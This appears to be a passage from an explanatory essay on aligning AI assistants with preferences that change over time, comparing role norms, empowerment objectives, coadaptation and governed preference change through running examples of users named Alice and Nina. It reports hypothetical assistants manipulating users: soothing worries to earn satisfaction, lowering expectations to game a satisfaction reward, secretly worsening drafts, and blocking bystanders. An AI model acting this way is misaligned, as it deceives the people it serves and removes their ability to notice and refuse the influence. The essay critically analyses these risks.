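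By this test, soothing Alice was illegitimate. She had asked for the opposite, and she couldn't stop or redirect a process she didn't know about. If she had talked to friends, thought about how she wanted to live, and decided to worry less, the same preference would have been legitimate.

### When only the new self approves

Contented Alice might disagree with that verdict. A person endorses a preference on reflection if, after informed and unpressured thought, they approve of it or of how they came to have it. If early Alice and contented Alice both approve of the change, there is little to argue about. But contented Alice might approve of a change that would have horrified early Alice.

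Pettigrew uses the example of Deborah to show why later approval isn't enough to justify a choice. Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She knows that if she doesn't wait, she will love that particular child and be glad she had them, but this is a bad reason not to wait.

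One problem with such reasoning is that it ignores what the person wants now. Another is that being glad of a choice doesn't mean it turned out well. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a reader gets so caught up in any book that they are always glad they chose it over the alternative, even though a bleak book leaves them miserable and a frothy one leaves them happy.

Contented Alice's approval may also be uninformed. To be informed, she would need to know what her doctor would say about her diet, and that the assistant soothed her worries because its training rewarded it for her satisfaction. If she withdraws her approval when she learns this, she and early Alice agree. But she might think it over and say that she used to be anxious all the time and would rather have a shorter life that she enjoys. Her endorsement would then meet the definition, even though early Alice would still object.

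In that case, how the assistant should treat Alice now is a separate question from whether it was entitled to change her. Her considered preference should usually decide what she eats now, because she bears the consequences and refusing her lunch won't restore early Alice's preferences. The assistant should still be honest about the risks and stop soothing her.

Alice's later approval doesn't show that the assistant was entitled to change her. When it began changing her, only the Alice who had asked for help eating well could give permission. If later approval could replace permission, any change would be justified as long as the system could make people like it.

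## Aligning with something other than current preferences

If no rule for choosing among Alice's successive preferences works well, perhaps an assistant should aim at something else. Researchers have proposed at least four other targets: norms for the assistant's role, the person's power to reach their own goals, a relationship in which both sides adapt, and a good process of preference change.

The alternatives to current preferences are easiest to compare on one request. Nina asks her assistant to write all her personal messages, from dinner plans to condolences. An assistant that follows her current preferences would start writing, and she might be glad of the time it saved. But her friends would think she had written the messages herself, and she might get out of the habit of putting her feelings into words.

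### Norms for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, as the people it affects would agree on them. Their case against preferences as the target runs roughly as follows:

1. People form preferences from their values, reasons and social norms. A preference is therefore evidence of what matters to someone, not the source of it.
2. A preference learned in one setting may not hold in another. Nina's liking for brisk work emails is poor evidence of how she would want to console a friend.
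3. Preferences change over a long relationship. An assistant can allow for missing information, but when someone changes through drift, choice or upheaval, the new preference may be no better informed than the old one.
4. Some preferences are bad guides even when they are stable. People adapt their wishes to oppressive circumstances, and some want to hurt others.
5. An assistant therefore needs a standard for deciding which preferences to act on, and preferences alone can't supply it.
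6. The right standard depends on the system's role. For a general assistant, it is the ideal of a good assistant.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think reward functions can still work well enough for some tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost. They also think RLHF already teaches norms, because annotators who judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful are applying a standard rather than reporting what they would like for themselves.

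For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant admits that it may not know what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person decide without pretending to know the best option. It gives weight to the values behind a request, lets those values develop without manipulation, and respects other people. Nobody can negotiate every detail with everyone, so they would also accept norms that people would agree to if they bargained. Written constitutions for AI already contain such norms, though a company usually has the final say over them.

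In Nina's case, the people affected include everyone who receives her messages. Her friends would hardly mind if the assistant confirmed a dinner time, but they might well reject a rule that let it pose as Nina to comfort them after a death. Nina might reject having a label on every text. A plausible compromise is that the assistant drafts messages, Nina approves anything personal, and the assistant never invents memories or feelings for her. The assistant would then turn down part of her request, but it would still have to learn her tone, what she wants to tell people, and which messages she considers personal.

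A defender of preferences can object to the fifth step, since people presumably accept a norm about condolence messages because they would rather live with it than without it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to conceding this in an example about copyright. Most users might enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories, but society could give copyright holders a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that one possible justification for this policy is that everyone would prefer it on reflection. In that case the norm does rest on preferences, though they are about rules rather than single answers.

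Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a different justification, that a norm should be one nobody can reasonably reject. This differs from adding up preferences, because someone who prefers an unfair rule for their own benefit doesn't thereby have a good objection to a fair one. But whether an objection is reasonable depends partly on how much the rule would burden the person objecting, which depends partly on what they want. So preferences still seem to be among the grounds for norms, even if they aren't the only ones.

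In practice, if people settle the norms outside the conversation, an assistant that aims to follow them gains nothing by changing what Nina wants. This protection weakens over decades, because a society that has got used to AI-written condolences may agree to looser norms.

### Power to reach one's own goals

An assistant could also avoid choosing among Nina's preferences by increasing what she is able to do, whatever she turns out to want. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next:

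Empowerment = H(S) − H(S given A)

Here A is the person's action, S is a later state of the world, and H is uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose Nina picks one of two doors at random. Her empowerment is 1 bit if the doors lead to different rooms, because her choice removes all the uncertainty about where she ends up, and 0 if both lead to the same room. The original definition takes the highest value that any way of choosing could produce. A variant called effective empowerment takes the value produced by the person's actual way of choosing, which is easier to estimate.

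Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used empowerment to help real people without inferring their goals, though their assistant couldn't outperform one that knew the goal. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Their method, Empower, works as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
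2. Have a language model estimate how likely each next piece of the actual text was.
3. Find the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Their combined probability falls from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.73 and 0.15 as each word is added. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer. The reasoning is that a programmer typing predictable text has little influence over the result, so the assistant can type it and let the programmer concentrate on the real decisions.

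Empower needs no ratings from people. Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on a language model's answers to 4,138 programming questions, in place of answers from human programmers. They then tested the assistants with a simulated programmer, whose success rate was on average 192% higher with Empower than with an assistant trained on continuations of a fixed or random length.

Eighteen people also tried Empower and a comparison assistant for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant used the same underlying model without the extra training and was limited to about 20 tokens per suggestion.

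| | Empower | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the participants, 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). They accepted a larger share of its suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with 21 for the other assistant (the first row multiplied by the third). People seem to have liked being interrupted less, which is a benefit, but these numbers don't show that they could build more of what they wanted. Some of Empower's advantage may also come from being trained on code at all, since the comparison assistant had no such training.

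Ellis and colleagues also suggest using the method for writing assistance. With Nina's messages, the assistant might fill in "Thanks for inviting me, I" and stop before she accepts or declines. That would leave the decision to her, but she asked for much more help than that. Predictability is also a worse guide here than in programming. "I'm so sorry about your dad" is easy to predict, so the method would have the assistant write it, yet her friend may care very much that Nina wrote those words herself.

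### When more options aren't what the person wants

Maximising a person's empowerment can conflict with helping them pursue a goal that closes off other goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family choosing to have a child. They will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to talk them out of having the child. Similarly, if Nina wants to tell her partner that she will move in, an assistant that maximises her empowerment might draft something vaguer to keep her options open.

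Myers and colleagues also prove a result in favour of empowerment. For a person who chooses noisily, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for reward averaged over all the goals they might have had, if the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the person could eventually reach every state of the world and that their possible goals are spread evenly over those states. The result is useful when an assistant knows nothing about someone, but a couple who have decided to have a child have a particular goal, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that goal alone.

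Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the usual measure has no clear connection with reaching goals at all. They propose to measure a person's power by:

Power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

Each C is the probability that the person would attain one possible goal, reduced if reaching it would take a long time. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has a power of log₂ 2 = 1. Someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has a power of log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0. Squaring the probabilities therefore favours a few dependable options over many doubtful ones. The measure also accounts for how people behave, so an option that Nina would never manage to use adds little.

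This is closer to what most people mean by power, but it doesn't solve the family's problem. If they could attain any of eight goals before having a child and only four afterwards, their power falls from 3 to 2, even if a child is what they wanted most. Having a child also makes new goals possible, such as teaching a daughter to swim, so the result depends on which goals the designers list. If they listed twenty holiday destinations and one entry for parenthood, the measure would count heavily against having children.

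Heitzig and Potham would build the list from data about people's goals in general. Their working hypothesis is that an assistant can be both safe and useful without knowing the actual goals of the person it is helping. That seems doubtful for Nina's messages, because the assistant at least needs to know when she wants to give up an option, which is a fact about her preferences.

An assistant that empowers its user can disempower other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with movable boxes. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did in 27–56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant was able to do. In some layouts the assistant blocked the bystander's way. In others it left the bystander trapped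 because freeing them would not have increased the user's empowerment.

Something similar could happen in conversation. If Nina's assistant politely deflects every request her brother makes to visit, nothing he writes will change the outcome. Yang and colleagues tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts where the original assistant had lowered it, but the user reached fewer of their goals. The designer also has to decide how much weight to give each person, which is partly a question about norms.

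### Adapting to each other

Nina and her assistant will learn about each other. She may find that it handles dinner plans well but writes flat condolence notes, and this may change what she wants to delegate. An assistant that models only her preferences doesn't account for what she learns about it.

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which people worked with robots in a scouting game with several goals of differing importance. The robots estimated how much each goal mattered to the user, and communicated so that the user could work out the robots' current priorities. According to *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), from BIGAI, a research institute involved in the work, the robots matched the user's values as early as a quarter of the way through the game, and users had an accurate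 picture of the robots' values by about halfway.

The user's true values were a fixed reference point for both sides. The experiment is therefore evidence that people and robots can quickly come to understand each other in a game, but it doesn't cover people whose values change as they play.

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, a proposal presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, go further. In their model, the person has a hidden internal state p, which can include trust, expectations and comfort. The system estimates p from cues such as speech or posture, and its own actions change p. It receives two rewards:

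- r_task(e, a), for progress on the task, where e is the state of the task and a is the system's action.
- r_sat(e, p, a), for the person's satisfaction with the interaction.

For example, a robot that notices a drop in trust might slow down or explain its movements. It would lose some time but repair the relationship. Tsoi and colleagues leave open how to weigh the two rewards against each other.

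The evidence so far is a small case study. Students took turns driving a four-legged Spot robot to a goal, with instructions to drive either competently or incompetently. Ratings of the robot's competence correlated with the instructions at 0.69 for observers who didn't know the instructions, and at 0.78 for the drivers themselves. This shows that a robot's movements affect what people think of it, as the model requires, but this is unsurprising. The robot was also driven by a person, and the study didn't examine anyone's values.

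Such an assistant might start by showing Nina every draft and pointing out where it was guessing. As she came to trust it with logistics, it would ask her about them less. If she read a message it had drafted for her sister and realised she would rather write to her sister herself, it would adapt to that too. It needs more information than an ordinary assistant does, because it has to estimate her trust and expectations as well as her preferences.

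The second reward also brings back the problem from Bob's case, because the system can change the state that determines its score. Tsoi and colleagues call this influential inseparability, meaning that a system that can improve someone's state of mind can use the same ability to manipulate them. In their model, people judge results against their expectations, so a system may earn satisfaction through pleasant surprises. An assistant could then score well by keeping Nina's expectations low, or by persuading her that her own messages are clumsy.

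Tsoi and colleagues reply that systems influence people whether or not anyone models that influence, and that designers can limit it only if they model it. They suggest, for instance, capping how quickly a system may change someone's trust. This is a good argument for including p in the model, but a weaker one for rewarding the system for p, because designers could measure Nina's trust to detect manipulation without training the assistant to raise it.

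### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran accept that assistants will change what people want, and they ask which changes to allow. In their model, the system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being over a whole period, but only in ways that meet five conditions. The table applies these conditions to Nina.

| Condition | What the system would track | What it could mean for Nina |
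|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Conflict between her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values | Saving time doesn't undermine her commitment to her friends |
| Endorsed | How dissatisfied she is when she looks back at the end | She doesn't regret having delegated her messages |
| Free of manipulation | How far her preferences move from where they would have been under a baseline | Her wish to delegate doesn't grow too far or too fast because of the assistant |
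| Well informed | Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences | She doesn't come to believe, wrongly, that her friends can't tell |
| Empowering | Her future options, when the system is unsure what she wants | She can still write her own messages and easily go back to doing so |

An assistant that met these conditions might write the dinner plans at once, but ask Nina for a first line before drafting anything to a close friend. After a few months, it might ask whether she was still happy with the arrangement.

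Kanwal and Tran give formulas for the first four conditions. The one for manipulation compares Nina's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under the baseline. If dₜ is the distance between them at time t, the limits are:

d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T ≤ B, and every dₜ ≤ δ

Suppose Nina's wish to delegate condolences would have stayed at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 without the assistant. With it, her wish rises to 0.3 in the first month and stays there, so d is 0.2 every month. If B is 1, the total exceeds the limit in the sixth month, although nothing has changed since the first. Any lasting change, even one she welcomes, would eventually exceed the limit. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, however suddenly the gap appears. Designers could fix both problems by limiting how much d grows from month to month,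 though a slow change could then continue indefinitely.

The other formulas also have gaps. The endorsement formula uses the preferences a person has at the end, which is a weaker test than endorsement on reflection, so contented Alice would pass it. The coherence formula counts only conflict, so an assistant could satisfy it by helping Nina make time for her friends or by getting her to care less about them. The conditions therefore have to be applied together, so that the limit on manipulation rules out the worst ways of meeting the others.

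### Who sets the conditions, and who measures them?

Kanwal and Tran describe their conditions as normative choices and leave the limits, the baseline and the ways of measuring distance as open research questions. Any measure of influence depends on its baseline. The assistant may change Nina a lot compared with her writing every message herself, but hardly at all compared with her using another company's assistant. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison depends on the setting, and that for education it might be a human tutor.

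They assign one part of the model to designers and institutions: how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. The company that sells the assistant could set the limits too, but it profits if Nina comes to depend on its product, so it has a reason to choose loose ones. Nina could set some limits herself, such as how often the assistant checks in with her, but she is less able to estimate what she would have wanted without the assistant. That estimate requires comparison groups, which a regulator or outside researchers could run.

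Measurement also depends on inferring Nina's goals, commitments and values. If the system mistakes her politeness for affection, it will protect the wrong friendships. This proposal may require more knowledge of preferences than any other, because the system must infer several layers of them, predict how they will change, and estimate how they would have changed otherwise.

A system that steers towards these conditions also shapes people. Suppose Nina already feels torn between her work and her friends when she starts using the assistant. If her inner conflict is above the permitted level, the assistant has to reduce it, which means changing her. The limit on influence may forbid a change that large, in which case no policy meets every condition and someone has to decide which one to relax. Also, some people would rather stay torn. Nina might think that both her work and her friends deserve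 more than she can give, and that feeling the strain is part of taking them seriously.

Kanwal and Tran would accept much of this, because they think influence is unavoidable and aim to govern it responsibly rather than to be neutral. Their approach does at least make designers write down which changes they are aiming for, so that others can object. It matters a lot whether Nina can object too. If the assistant tells her it is asking for a first line to keep her in practice, she can agree or tell it to stop. If it secretly makes its drafts to her sister a little worse so that Nina will write them herself, it might score equally well on all five conditions, but Nina would have no way of knowing there was anything to refuse.
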